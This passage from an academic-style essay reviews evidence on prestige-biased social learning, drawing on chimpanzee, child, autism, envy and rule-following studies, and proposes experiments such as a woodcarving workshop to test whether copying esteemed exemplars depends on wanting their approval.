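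Chellappoo's *Rethinking prestige bias* raises a deeper objection, that "prestige bias" may not name one thing. Henrich and Gil-White describe prestigious people as confident, relaxed and often self-deprecating, but she points out that plenty of people with no special standing behave the same way. Experimenters use stand-ins for prestige that suit the theory they are testing. Chellappoo says they have "pruned" the concept, and she doubts their results are evidence about prestige as most people understand it.

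Her paper appeared a few months before the first quiz, but its criticism applies fully to that quiz. A player whom others copied 20 times had received no respect, gifts or deference, and was represented only by numbers. The result therefore gives little reason to think that people would copy a respected elder in private.

Leaving so much out of the quizzes is partly an advantage when asking whether copying requires a wish for esteem. Atkisson and colleagues divide prestige bias into four parts: producing information that others can copy, giving deference, valuing prestige and paying attention to who has it. In their account, the teacher values prestige and the learner pays attention to who has it. They think the full phenomenon needs all four parts, but the quizzes show that a learner can use other people's choices when almost everything else is missing. If prestige bias is a bundle of several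 tendencies, at least one of them works without deference, admiration or any evident wish for standing.

The quizzes arguably support Chellappoo's other argument, that goal-directed choice may explain the evidence as well as an evolved bias does. Players preferred scores to prestige, preferred prestige from the relevant subject, and copied less when the available information was poor. Anyone trying to win $20 would do much the same without a special tendency to follow the prestigious. The arrowhead experiment fits goal-directed choice less well, because students gave weight to useless viewing times, but they could not have known at the start that the times were random.

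This dispute matters a great deal for the theory of separate adaptations but much less for the apprentice. Whichever side is right, the apprentice could be following the crowd because they want a boat that stays dry.

### An experiment with an exemplar whose approval matters

None of these studies compared copying in private with copying in front of others. The quizzes show that people sometimes copy in private, but not how much more or less they would copy in public. A player might copy more if the person she copied would find out and take it as a compliment, and less if the whole group could see that she didn't know the answer.

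Private copying of useful things is also limited evidence, because all three explanations allow for it. In the quizzes, copying could earn a point and perhaps a step towards $20, so people had a reason to copy even when nobody was watching. The explanations differ about whether people would privately copy useless things, such as the builder's blue cap, but even there an imagined audience could take the place of a real one.

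An experiment could deal with both problems by giving learners a useless trait to copy and then changing what the exemplar approves of. Suppose researchers recruit pupils for a woodcarving workshop and first ask them, among many other questions, whose good opinion they want. The exemplar, a carver most of them admire, always uses a knife with a blue handle. The pupils try handles in five colours and find that the colour makes no difference to the work. Each pupil then takes a knife from a box for a final session alone.

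The researchers would divide the pupils at random into four groups. The first group works with another teacher and never learns which colour the carver uses, which shows how many people choose blue anyway. The second group knows that the carver will watch their final session, and the third knows that nobody will. The fourth also works unseen, but during the workshop the carver mentions, in a friendly way, that he would rather pupils used red because he keeps mistaking their knives for his own. The knives from the final session will stay in another building, so choosing red there would do him no good.

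To keep the sessions private, the researchers would only count the handles left in the box after each group had chosen, without recording who took which knife. They would tell the pupils this in advance. The explanations then make different predictions about how many pupils choose blue, compared with the group that never saw the carver.

| Why pupils might choose blue | The carver will watch | Nobody will watch | Nobody will watch, and he prefers red |
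|---|---|---|---|
| Only because it is useful | No more than usual | No more than usual | No more than usual |
| To win his actual approval | More | No more than usual | No more than usual |
| To enjoy his imagined approval | More | More | No more than usual, or fewer |
| Because whatever he does seems attractive | More | More | More |

If all five colours are equally popular, about 20% of pupils should choose blue without any influence from the carver. With about 140 pupils in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35% at the conventional 5% significance level. That makes 560 people in all, somewhat more than took part in the larger quiz. They would also need several carvers, since one man's manner might make his remark about red sound like an order.

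The carver should also teach something useful, such as a grip that makes cleaner cuts. Pupils could drop their carvings unsigned into a bin for each group, and judges who don't know which group made which carvings could look for the marks of that grip. All the explanations predict that pupils will use the grip in private. If they don't, they probably didn't learn much from the carver, and their choice of handles will be hard to interpret.

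Even in this experiment, a pupil might choose blue because she imagines a friend who would be thrilled to see her with a knife like the carver's, whatever the carver thinks. The researchers could reduce this problem by having pupils drop their knife tickets, without names, into separate boxes according to whether they had earlier said they wanted the carver's good opinion, and then comparing the two groups. If imagined approval from the carver explains the blue handles, his preference for red should matter mostly to the pupils who wanted his good opinion.

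## Do learners who care little for esteem still copy the esteemed?

The carving workshop would compare pupils who want the carver's good opinion with pupils who don't. Another approach is to study learners who have little interest in being admired. If they still prefer to copy high-status companions, copying can't depend on wanting esteem. Chimpanzees, small children and autistic people are plausible candidates. Psychologists have also asked whether adults who admire someone without envying them try to do better themselves.

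The argument requires evidence that each group's members copy esteemed people and that they don't much want esteem themselves. Researchers have mostly looked for these in separate studies with different subjects, and for some groups they have good evidence of only one.

### Chimpanzees

Horner, Proctor and colleagues (2010), in *Prestige Affects Cultural Learning in Chimpanzees*, worked with two groups of chimpanzees at a research station near Atlanta. In each group they trained two females to post plastic tokens in a box for food. One female used a spotted box and the other a striped box ten metres away. One was older, held one of the highest ranks in the group and had introduced new behaviours several times before. The other was younger, ranked near the bottom and had never introduced any. The researchers swapped the boxes between the two groups, so a general liking for spots could not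 explain the results.

For ten days, the other chimpanzees could watch both females at work for 20 minutes a day. In each group, the two females gave the same number of demonstrations (33 each in one group, 46 each in the other) and earned the same food. The other chimpanzees then had three sessions to take a turn themselves, and in both groups they put more tokens into the older female's box.

The evidence is weaker than the number of tokens suggests. The pooled count gives a p-value below 0.0001, but it treats each token as separate evidence, even though one chimpanzee could post many. When the researchers counted by animal, only eight chimpanzees had used one box more than the other, and at least one of them preferred the low-ranking female's box. The difference was still significant at the 5% level, in a test that looked only for an effect in the predicted direction. The chimpanzees could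 also watch one another during the test sessions, so some may have copied the first few to choose a box.

Horner and colleagues call the older female's advantage prestige. But she differed from her rival in age, rank and past success, and they accept that separating these would take further experiments. Her rank may have rested on dominance. Her past success might explain the result without any regard for her standing, since chimpanzees who had got food by copying her would have learned that she was worth watching. Nobody tested whether the watchers noticed whom other chimpanzees attended to or freely deferred to, so this was not a test of prestige bias in the narrow sense.

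The researchers doubt that fear explains the copying. They saw no aggression over which box an animal used, and the watchers stayed no farther from the older female than from the younger one. But the distance comparison used nine animals and could easily have missed a modest difference. A nervous subordinate might also have good reason to keep a high-ranking female in view.

*Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations* (Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello, 2012) addresses a separate question, whether chimpanzees care what others think of them. The study tested 14 other chimpanzees in Leipzig, who could pull a rope to move a platform of grapes, raisins and food pellets. In a helping task, pulling the rope brought the food within reach of a low-ranking female in another room. In a "stealing" task, it took the food away from her, but the thief couldn't eat it either,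 because the researchers expected chimpanzees to steal almost every time if they could eat the food. A high-ranking male watched some sessions and was absent from others.

The researchers also tested 96 five-year-olds. In one task, children could take a sticker meant for another child, and in the other they could leave a spare one for her. Some children were alone and others had an unfamiliar child watching them.

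| Share of trials | With an observer | Without an observer |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-olds stole | 4% | 24% |
| Five-year-olds helped | 28% | 11% |
| Chimpanzees stole | 20% | 23% |
| Chimpanzees helped | 34% | 36% |

The drop in stealing among children was statistically significant, but the rise in helping was not quite (p = 0.07). The chimpanzees behaved almost identically in both conditions.

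One would expect this of an animal with no interest in looking generous. It is weaker evidence that chimpanzees don't care at all how they look, because the male may not have cared whether a low-ranking female got her raisins. Engelmann and colleagues thought a high-ranking observer should have made a thief hesitate, but they acknowledge that chimpanzees might care about a reputation for competence or some other quality. They also suspect that chimpanzees can't think about what another animal thinks of them. If so, chimpanzees could not want a good reputation in the way people do, but they might still enjoy another animal's friendly attention.

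Chimpanzees seek rank. Engelmann and colleagues had wondered whether they would steal more in front of the male, since chimpanzees put on displays that seem meant to impress others with their power. They didn't steal more, but an animal that competes for rank is still a poor example of a learner with no interest in standing. An apprentice with the same motives might not care whether anyone admired her boats, but she would still want control of the slipway.

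The two studies fit the theory of separate adaptations but add little to it. Jiménez and Mesoudi note that Henrich and Gil-White thought prestige was probably unique to humans. If chimpanzees also prefer to copy individuals of high standing, part of that preference may have evolved before the wish for freely given deference. But this follows only if the chimpanzees copied the older female for more than her record of success.

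### Preschool children

Experiments with children give better evidence about the copying itself. Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012), in *Prestige-biased cultural learning*, varied only which adult other people looked at. In their first experiment, 23 three- and four-year-olds watched a video of two adults playing with toys on opposite sides of a room. Two bystanders came in and looked at only one of the adults for ten seconds. In later clips, each adult appeared alone and showed a preference, such as for blue or yellow water, or for using balls or blocks with a new toy. The children then chose between the same options.

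The odds that a child would follow an adult were 2.37 times higher if she was the one the bystanders had watched (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.58). The effect appeared for toys and for food and drink. But when the adults disagreed about which object a made-up word such as "stroop" referred to, the children showed no clear preference for the watched adult's answer.

A second experiment, with 48 children, varied what the adults were doing while the bystanders watched. If a woman had attracted attention while using objects, children followed her on objects but not on food, and the reverse was true if she had attracted attention while eating and drinking. Within the same kind of activity, children followed the watched woman about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if they had been indifferent. The odds of following a woman were 4.75 times higher (1.91 to 11.8) when the bystanders watched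 her than when they watched her rival. This ratio makes the effect sound bigger than it was because it compares odds of about 69 to 31 with odds of about 31 to 69.

The children gave little sign of admiring the woman they copied, and were no more likely to want her as a playmate than the other woman. When the experimenters asked whom the bystanders had looked at, only 22 of the 48 children named one of the women, and 12 of those 22 were right, which is about what guessing would produce. It is hard to believe they were seeking the approval of someone whose popularity they couldn't recall, especially since she was on video and could not have seen what they chose.

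The children may have wanted to please the experimenter. If so, they might have used the bystanders' attention to work out which answer was right, copying one person to win another's approval, as pupils often do. This explanation works less well for a later test, in which the children expected a machine to give them a sticker only if they used it correctly. Wanting the sticker was enough reason to copy whoever seemed to know how to use the machine.

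The bystanders' gaze might also have made one woman more memorable, without telling the children anything about her. Chudek and colleagues reply that a more memorable woman should have been easier to copy in every activity, but the children copied her only in the kind of activity the bystanders had watched. That is a good reply, though the researchers say the bias could be either innate or acquired early. A later study, *Unselective Overimitators* (Chudek, Baron and Birch, 2016), found that children did not prefer the watched adult when copying unnecessary actions, so the effect may be limited to some kinds of behaviour.

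The claim that these children didn't yet want esteem depends on their age. In interview studies, children did not talk about the impression they were making until they were about eight. But Engelmann and colleagues found that five-year-olds adjusted their behaviour for an observer, and five is about the age when children can first reason about what someone else thinks of them. If three- and four-year-olds already copy people whom others watch, copying seems to come before wanting esteem.

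More recent work suggests that some children may already care about their reputation at the age when Chudek and colleagues found them following the watched adult. *Early Reputation Management* reports that three-year-olds were more generous after exposure to eyes. *The Emergence of Lying for Reputational Concerns in 5-Year-Olds* reports that children aged three to five lied more in a guessing game if they had been told they had a reputation for being smart.

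Managing a reputation also takes skill, and a child may want approval long before she has it. According to *Being honest won't pay*, five-year-olds exaggerate to their peers how many stickers they gave away, but children begin to predict that other people will lie for the sake of reputation only at about seven. Wanting approval could come earlier still. A two-year-old who shouts for her father to watch her jump wants him to look and be pleased, though she isn't managing his opinion of her. Byrnes means something like this when he says that children crave admiration remarkably early, and experiments on stealing stickers don't test for this desire.

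The evidence from children is therefore fairly good that a learner can follow other people's attention before she seeks a reputation. It doesn't show that she can do so without wanting anybody's approval, because there may be no age at which a child copies adults without caring what any of them think of her.

### Autistic people

Adults tend to behave more generously when someone is watching, but Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues (2011), in *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism*, found that an observer made no difference to how much autistic adults gave to charity. The autistic adults did notice the observer, since they, like the comparison group, did better on an attention test when someone else was present.

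Autistic adults would be close to ideal subjects for testing whether copying requires a wish for esteem if, as Izuma and colleagues concluded, autistic people lack the ability to take into account what others think of them. *Reputation management* (2013) gives good reason to doubt that conclusion. In its experiment with 19 autistic and 20 typical adults, the autistic adults again gave no more to charity when someone watched. But for half of the participants, the observer would receive one of their gifts, and they knew he would later have a chance to give them something. In this condition, both groups gave the observer more when he was watching, though the increase was smaller among the autistic adults.

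People who adjust their gifts according to who is watching, and what that person might do in return, can evidently consider how they look to the observer. According to the paper, autistic adults may expect less reciprocity from others and so have less reason to manage their reputations. If so, the fact that they manage their reputations less is weak evidence of whether they want to be esteemed.

The charity results have two possible explanations, and only the first would make an autistic apprentice's copying informative. She might find the builder's approval less rewarding than other apprentices do, or she might want it just as much but find it harder to tell what he thinks of her. The Transmitter's *Peer pressure* mentions both possibilities and says that brain imaging lends some support to the idea that autistic people find social acceptance less rewarding. But according to *Audience effects*,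 about 30% of autistic people also have social anxiety disorder. People with that disorder are unlikely to be indifferent to what others think, since they usually respond more strongly to an audience, especially an unfriendly one.

Results from children are less consistent. *Reputation Management in Children on the Autism Spectrum* reports that autistic children playing an online giving game gave an anonymous player fewer points when someone observed them. When their reputation was more openly at risk, some chose to protect it and others didn't. The typical children in the study did not respond to the observer, although Engelmann and colleagues had found that five-year-olds stole less in front of another child. Since typical children can also fail a test of reputational concern, an autistic child's failure on it is weak evidence of what she wants.

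These experiments are about giving, but the argument is also about copying. An autistic adult who ignores observers when she donates might still go to the most respected boat builder for advice, or she might judge every boat for herself. To find out, researchers could give the same adults a donation task and an anonymous quiz like Brand and colleagues'. The quiz would be especially useful here because participants can see whom others follow without having to read anyone's gaze or manner.

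If the adults whose donations didn't change in front of an observer followed the most-copied player as often as everyone else did, that would be good evidence that a person can use prestige to decide whom to copy without much concern for her own reputation. If they copied less, the result would be harder to interpret, because they might lack a motive for copying or might just trust their own answers more.

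### Admiration without envy

The adult who most resembles the apprentice admires somebody's success without envying it. Psychologists who study envy often distinguish benign envy from malicious envy. Benign envy is frustration that someone else is better off, together with a wish to have what he has. Malicious envy includes a wish that he would lose it. Dutch has a separate word for each, *benijden* and *afgunst*. Neither is the same as prestige-seeking, since the apprentice could envy the builder's dry boat as well as his reputation. But envy, unlike admiration, always includes an unwelcome comparison with someone else.

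This matters because admiration might not make people work harder. Van de Ven, Zeelenberg and Pieters (2011), in *Why envy outperforms admiration*, argued that benign envy does and admiration does not. They measured how many hours students planned to study in the next semester, how long people worked on a task and how well they did on an intelligence test. Their conclusion agrees with Kierkegaard, who called admiration "happy self-surrender" and envy "unhappy self-assertion". If they are right, an apprentice who admires the builder and doesn't mind that he is better than she is may not work any harder at building boats.

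In these experiments, admiration was more common among people who thought that effort was futile or improvement was hard, which weakens this conclusion. According to The Psychologist, the researchers led some students to think that effort leads to success and others to think that it is futile, then asked how they felt about a more successful person named de Groot. The first group was more likely to feel benign envy, and the second was more likely to feel admiration. In the paper's fourth study, too, people who thought they could improve felt benign envy and performed better, while those who thought improvement was hard felt more admiration and no urge to do better. People who believe that effort is futile have little reason to try, whatever they feel about de Groot. The apprentice thinks she can learn to steam planks, so she may not be like the admirers in these studies.

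Van de Ven himself later got a different result. For *Envy and admiration* (van de Ven, 2017), he asked 162 Americans and 183 Dutch students to recall a time when someone else was better off than they were, then rate what they had felt and wanted to do. People who had felt more admiration also reported a stronger wish to improve, even after he controlled for envy. Schindler and colleagues found something similar in 2015. Van de Ven now thinks the 2011 studies may have had too few participants to detect an effect of admiration.

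Van de Ven also suggests that envy and admiration may work at different speeds. Envy is unpleasant, so people act quickly to end it. Admiration may lead someone to look for what she finds important and work at it over a longer period, and a question about next semester's study hours would miss that later work. This explanation would suit boatbuilding, which takes years to learn, but he offers it as an idea for further research.

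To measure the wish to improve, he asked people how much they had wanted what the other person had, felt inspired to get it and wanted to put in effort for it. None of these questions mentions being admired, so someone with no interest in esteem could agree with all of them. But what a respondent wanted could have been a prize, a promotion or the other person's popularity, so the answers don't show that esteem played no part.

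Admiration also went with a wish to affiliate with the other person, and neither kind of envy did. Henrich and Gil-White's theory and Byrnes's would both predict this, and it seems to support the view that people who admire someone want a relationship with them as well as their skills. But van de Ven measured affiliation with four statements, two about praising the other person and wanting to be close to them, and two about seeing them as a role model and wanting to be more like them in general. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest, so he reasonably combined them into one score. That score can't show whether some people want to be like the person they admire without wanting to be near them.

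The results also rely on people's memories, and they don't show that anyone copied anything. A student might remember feeling inspired by a friend's marks but have kept studying exactly as before. Still, the claim that admiration leaves people idle looks much weaker than it did in 2011. Adults who admire someone seem able to want to improve without also being envious.

### How people differ in copying and in wanting esteem

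None of these studies measured both how much its subjects wanted esteem and how readily they copied the esteemed. Any claim about learners who care little for esteem therefore has to combine results from different groups, such as the chimpanzees in Atlanta and those in Leipzig.

There is some evidence about who copies more, but it is hard to tell why. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe experiments by Little and colleagues in which women rated the attractiveness of men's faces. Each man appeared with a woman and a number showing how popular she was. In the second experiment, women aged 16 to 25 found a man more attractive if the woman with him was popular, while older women were not influenced. Little and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that older women have more experience of their own to rely on.

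The wish for esteem could produce the same pattern. Engelmann and colleagues say that concern with reputation peaks in adolescence, so the younger women may have cared more about choosing men whom popular women would approve of. Jiménez and Mesoudi offer another explanation, which is that many of the older women were rating men much younger than themselves and may not have been interested in any of them.

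In an exploratory analysis of the arrowhead experiment, students relied more on other people's attention and success when their last three hunts had gone badly. One would expect this of people who want better arrowheads. It is weaker evidence about esteem, though someone who has just failed three times may also feel a greater need for other people's good opinion.

A direct study could begin by giving participants existing psychological scales for the desire for respect and admiration. Researchers would need to add questions about wanting the approval of particular people, which such scales can miss. Several weeks later, the participants would play an anonymous quiz in which they could copy the answers of players whom others had often copied.

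In Brand and colleagues' quiz, nearly everyone who looked at how often others had been copied followed the most-copied player, so that choice reveals little about how people differ. A new study could instead give each player a small bonus and let them spend part of it, on any question, to see whom others had copied. It would also record how often they paid to see a random player's answer, to account for people who are unsure of themselves.

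Suppose the average player pays on 20% of questions to see whom others copied. If the players who least want esteem also pay on about 20%, wanting esteem is unrelated to paying. If they pay on 12% and those who most want esteem pay on 28%, the desire for esteem encourages copying, but people can copy without it. Copying would seem to require that desire only if players who hardly wanted esteem almost never paid. The correlation across the whole group could be positive in both of the last two cases, so the researchers would have to look separately at the players who least want esteem.

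The researchers would also need more people than a typical experiment of this kind, because neither measurement would be perfect. Suppose people's scores would correlate at 0.8 if they took the questionnaire twice, and at 0.6 if they repeated the copying measure. A true correlation of 0.3 between the wish and the copying would then appear as about 0.21, and the researchers would need about 180 players for an 80% chance of detecting it. They would need more to show that there is little or no connection. With 390 players and an observed correlation of zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.1. After allowing for the imperfect measurements, the true correlation could still be as high as 0.14.

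The quiz tests only useful copying, on which the three explanations agree, so even a clear result would not help to choose between them. The same questionnaires would be more informative in the carving workshop, where the blue handles serve no purpose. Pupils could drop their tickets into one of three boxes, depending on whether they had earlier scored low, middling or high for wanting approval.

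If copying useless things depends on wanting approval, the low scorers who worked unseen should choose blue no more often than pupils who never learned the carver's colour. Since only a third of the pupils would be low scorers, each group would need to be three times as large as before, with about 420 pupils. Even then, a low score would show only that a pupil wants approval less than most people do, and perhaps very few pupils don't want it at all.

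## Can norms be learned this way, or only skills?

A villager who copies a good fisher's way of setting a net catches more fish, so she has a reason to keep doing it. If she also copies his habit of letting older people land their boats first, she just gets home later. An apprentice who copied the builder's refusal to sell hulls with hidden flaws would give up much more.

The three explanations of copying make mostly the same predictions about the net but different ones about the hull. On Henrich and Gil-White's theory, learners often can't tell which of an exemplar's habits matter, so they copy his scruples along with his techniques. If people copy only through ordinary reward learning, the apprentice might try the scruple but should drop it when she finds it only costs her money. If she copies the builder because she wants his approval, she should keep it as long as his good opinion, real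 or imagined, is worth more to her than the lost sales.

### Advice that a learner can check

People can often check a useful fact they are told before relying on it. Lightner and Hagen (2021), in *Acculturation and market integration are associated with greater trust among Tanzanian Maasai*, asked 225 Maasai herders to imagine that a man from their community had told them to move their livestock to good grass and water about a day's walk away. They stood to gain a lot if he was right and lose a lot if he was wrong.

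Some herders heard that the man had a lot of *nkanyit*, a Maasai word for respect that also suggests fear, deference and wealth in cattle. Others heard that he was someone they knew from experience to be generally knowledgeable. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that, if prestige bias was at work, herders would trust the respected man more and be less likely to check what he said.

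The results supported neither prediction. In both groups, about two-thirds of the herders did not trust the advice at all and about a quarter trusted it completely. Most would have gone to look at the grazing first, including 82% of those with the respected adviser and 86% of the others. A rival account, in which people weigh the risks to themselves, fit the results somewhat better. Herders whose households were short of food trusted the advice more, and those who were wealthier or depended more on livestock trusted it less, but none of these factors reliably affected whether they would check it.

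The study suggests that respect adds little when people can judge an adviser for themselves and have a lot to lose. It doesn't show that the herders ignored prestige, because nobody heard the advice from a man who was neither respected nor known to be knowledgeable. Respect for an adviser may have worked about as well as personal experience of him. The description also mixed prestige with dominance, and neither man was said to know anything about that particular grazing.

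The herders could walk to the pasture and look, but the apprentice has no similar way to find out whether she should be honest with strangers. She can check whether honesty benefits her, and in the case of the hidden flaw it doesn't.

### Three reasons to keep the builder's rule

The apprentice might refuse to sell a flawed hull only because she fears that the builder will throw her out of his yard or that buyers will stop coming. If so, we should expect her to stop following the rule when he dies, unless someone else might catch her. A builder in a story can't punish her, though she might learn from the story what her neighbours punish. She also has nothing to fear if the builder is alive but neither he nor anyone else will ever find out. However, Henrich and colleagues mention evidence that some prestigious leaders came to be seen as powerful ancestor spirits after their deaths, as people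 retold their stories. An apprentice who believed that such a spirit was watching her yard might fear a dead builder more than a living one.

Her second possible reason is that she wants the builder's approval. If only his actual approval matters to her, then once he is dead or certain never to find out, she has no more reason to be honest than in the first case. But Byrnes's Approval Reward also responds to imagined approval, so she could keep refusing to sell flawed hulls because she pictures the builder nodding. A fictional builder would work just as well, and a vivid one might influence her for longer than a real builder whose face she has begun to forget.

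Or she might value the norm itself. She learned it from the builder, but now she refuses to sell the hull because she thinks it would be wrong. It then makes no difference whether he is dead, fictional or unaware of what she does.

Imagined approval and valuing the norm therefore predict the same behaviour in all three situations. They predict different behaviour if she changes her mind about the builder. Suppose that after his funeral she finds a ledger showing that he sold flawed hulls to strangers whenever he could. If she was honest for his imagined approval, she should become less strict, unless she starts to imagine someone else's approval. If she values honesty itself, she will think less of him and keep refusing.

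She may also care about the buyer, who could drown. If so, the builder only has to show her how a hidden flaw sinks a boat. She then learns the norm much as she would learn a skill, because it serves something she already wants. This wouldn't work for the custom of letting older people land first if she didn't care how long they waited.

Smith's account suggests that a person might need approval to acquire a value but not to keep it. An apprentice could learn a scruple because she wants to please someone, and still hold to it after she stops caring what that person thinks.

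### Obeying a pointless rule in private

*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) comes close to comparing these motives directly, in experiments with 14,034 people, most of them recruited online. In the basic task, participants moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. They each started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The instructions said that the rule was to wait for green, but also that participants would earn most by moving as fast as possible. Nobody punished them for jumping the light, and doing so affected nobody else.

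Waiting cost participants about half of what they could earn, yet 70% waited. Among those who first had to answer questions about how the payments worked, 58% waited. Fear of sanctions can't easily explain why so many waited.

Other participants said what they would do in five situations, which ranged from almost nobody else obeying the rule to almost everybody obeying it. 28% said they would obey when at most a fifth of other people did, and 56% said they would when more than four-fifths did. The results were similar when the situations differed instead in how many people disapproved of breaking the rule. About a fifth of participants said they would obey in every situation, and about a third said they would never obey.

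In a later set of experiments, 55% of participants obeyed the basic rule. When breaking it also cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, 61% obeyed. Adding a 10% chance that a rule-breaker would lose all her earnings made almost no difference, but raising that chance to 90% increased obedience to 78%. Most people who obeyed under the stronger threat would probably have obeyed without it.

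Gächter and colleagues treat people who follow a rule regardless of what others do or think as having an intrinsic respect for rules. In the later experiments, these people made up about 27% of participants in the basic task. This is the best evidence here that some people value a norm for itself, but a participant who ignores what strangers think may still want the approval of someone she imagines, such as her mother. People more prone to shame were also more likely to obey the rule, which could be because they imagined someone's disapproval or because they hated to fall short of their own standards.

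The experimenters told the participants the rule, so the participants did not learn it from anyone they admired. The results show that many people will follow a costly rule in private, but not that they would learn one by watching a respected boatbuilder.

### Children who copy useless actions

Children pick up pointless practices by watching. If an adult taps a box before opening it, many children will tap it too, even though they can see that tapping does nothing. Psychologists call this overimitation. It resembles following a norm because the extra action does not help the child get what is in the box.

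Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2019), in *Are you watching me?*, tested whether children copy unnecessary actions for an audience. An adult showed 86 children, aged 4 to 11, how to get toys out of transparent boxes. She included one unnecessary action each time, then told the child to get the toy out as quickly as possible. She stayed and watched some children, turned her back to others, and left and shut the door for the rest. A hidden camera recorded what the children did.

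| What the demonstrator did | Average number of useless actions copied, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Watched the child | 2.77 |
| Turned her back | 1.83 |
| Left the room | 2.77 |

If children copied only to please someone who could see them, they should have copied less when she left. If they only wanted to learn the right way to open a box, her turning her back shouldn't have mattered.

Marsh and colleagues offer two explanations. Young children often assume that an absent adult knows what is going on, so those left alone may have behaved as though she could see them, while those who saw her back knew that she couldn't. Alternatively, the children she turned away from without a word may have felt rejected and become less keen to do things her way. Copying is partly social in both explanations, and the experiment doesn't show which is right. Each group also had only about 30 children. The averages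 for being watched and being left alone were identical, but the estimates were uncertain enough that there could still be a large difference in either direction.

Children probably don't copy such actions only because they think the actions work. In an earlier study by the same researchers, *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, 2014), 94 children rated each action from very sensible to very silly. They were more likely to copy actions they considered silly than ones they considered sensible.

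Results from other studies differ on what happens when the demonstrator leaves. According to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, children copy few useless actions after an experimenter has left the room, and copy less from people with little authority, such as other children. They may stop copying altogether if the experimenter says the experiment is over. This would make sense if they took the actions to be the rules of a particular game, which no longer apply when it ends.

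Adults copy useless actions too. In *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, participants performed an average of 4.1 or 4.2 useless actions out of five when at least one demonstrator stayed, and 2.8 when both left. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the comparison included only 36 people and could easily have missed a real effect.

*Social Learning in the Real-World* avoids some of these problems because its participants did not know they were in an experiment. Of the 100 who saw someone perform a useless sequence of actions, 84 performed at least part of it, compared with 18 of the 121 who saw no demonstration. The participants had no experimenter to please and did not interact with the demonstrator, though some may have thought the actions worked.

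People therefore sometimes copy useless actions without an obvious audience, which is encouraging for an apprentice who doesn't care what anyone thinks. But nobody chose these demonstrators for being esteemed. In Chudek, Baron and Birch's study, bystanders' attention did not affect whose useless actions children copied. Tapping a box also takes a child only a second or two, whereas the builder's scruple could cost the apprentice a month's income.

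### How copying a leader could spread cooperation

*The Big Man Mechanism* examines whether people could learn costly norms by copying prestigious leaders. A Big Man is a kind of Melanesian leader who holds no office. His influence depends on the followers he attracts through his skill in activities such as gardening, oratory and war. Henrich, Chudek and Boyd asked whether copying such leaders could spread cooperation even if nobody punished cheats, cared about reputation or met the same people twice.

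The builder's refusal to sell a flawed hull can serve as an example if buyers judge every yard in the district by the worst hulls sold there. Each refusal then costs the builder c and brings a total benefit b, shared equally by the group's n members. Each member gets b/n whether or not she is honest herself.

In the model, children learn to be honest or dishonest by copying adults, and are more likely to copy those who did better. The children grow up and join random groups, each with one prestigious leader. The leader acts first. Each follower copies the leader with probability p, and otherwise does what she learned as a child. Everyone receives an equal share of the benefits, and the next generation then learns from these adults.

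One might expect dishonesty to win, since a dishonest builder shares the district's good name without paying for it. But copying makes the members of a group more alike. Honest followers are more likely to have an honest leader, and therefore honest companions. In a large group, the chance that any two followers both copied the leader is p², and honesty spreads if

p² × b > c

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half the population starts out honest and that followers copy their leader 70% of the time. After the copying, an honest builder in a large group will be surrounded by people who are on average about 75% honest, and a dishonest one by people who are only about 25% honest. If the total benefit b is 3 and the cost c is 1, the honest builder ends up with about 1.24 and the dishonest one with 0.77, so children copy honest adults more often. For this to happen if followers copied their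 leader only half the time, the total benefit would have to be more than four times the cost. At 20%, it would have to be more than 25 times the cost.

Group size matters most when leaders have little influence. If p is below about 0.4, cooperation spreads under far fewer conditions in groups of 20 than in groups of five, because the leader's own contribution is a larger part of the total in a small group. But if p is above about 0.8, size makes little difference, because nearly all the followers do the same thing.

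The baseline model assumes that followers keep what they copy. Henrich and colleagues then give each copied habit a probability s of lasting. In a large group, honesty then spreads only if s × p² × b is greater than c. If followers go along with their leader out of fear or deference and later return to their old ways, s is zero and honesty can't spread in a large group. The builder's scruple can spread through the district only if apprentices keep it after they leave the yard.

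None of this requires followers to want prestige, since they gain nothing in the model from being admired by the leader or anyone else. But Henrich and colleagues choose the values of p and s without modelling the motives behind them. A real apprentice might copy the scruple, and keep it, only because she wants the builder's approval. The model can't exclude this, because it would work the same way whatever her motive.

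It also assumes that learners can't easily tell which of a leader's habits help him and which hurt him. This is plausible for a hunter's rituals but less so for the scruple, since the apprentice can see that turning away a buyer doesn't stop a boat leaking. Henrich and colleagues checked whether natural selection would favour people who copied leaders less, and found that such people would do neither better nor worse once cooperation was common. But such people ignore good and bad examples alike. While cooperation was still spreading, someone who ignored only the costly examples would save money and still benefit from her neighbours' honesty.

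Henrich and colleagues cite an experiment in which some players received gold stars and applause after a trivia contest. The players thought the stars were for doing well, but they were effectively random. Each starred player was then paired anonymously with unstarred players, never the same one twice, and the two partners took turns choosing whether to cooperate. When their partner chose first, unstarred players copied the starred partner 45% of the time, while starred players copied the unstarred partner only 30% of the time.

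This suggests that even a little prestige can make a person's cooperation more influential when nobody's reputation is at stake. But in each comparison, the followers differed as well as the leaders. Starred players cooperated only 13% of the time when they went second, so the gap might be because having a star made them less willing to follow. And a player who cooperates after someone else does may be returning a favour instead of learning a norm.

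### Admiration as a guide to goodness

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks that admiration gives us a reason to adopt an exemplar's standards. Her view, which she calls exemplarism and set out in *Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2017), starts with particular people instead of a definition of goodness. In *Moral exemplars in theory and practice*, Zagzebski (2013) argues that we can point to good people, and mean "persons like that", before we know what makes them good, just as people could point to gold and talk about it long before anyone knew its atomic structure.

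She defines other moral ideas by referring to these people. A virtue is a trait we admire in them. A right act is what they would think the reasons best support in the circumstances, and a good outcome is one they aim at. A good life is the kind they desire.

We identify these exemplars through admiration, which also makes us want to imitate them. If Zagzebski is right, an apprentice who admires the builder's honesty already has some motive to be honest, without wanting him to admire her. She may want to be admirable, which is close to what Smith called the love of praiseworthiness. Zagzebski thinks we learn whom to admire largely from stories, including fictional ones, so an exemplar need not be alive or even real. She mentions an interpretation in which Confucius took the long-dead Duke of Zhou as his exemplar, and Confucius's students then took Confucius as theirs.

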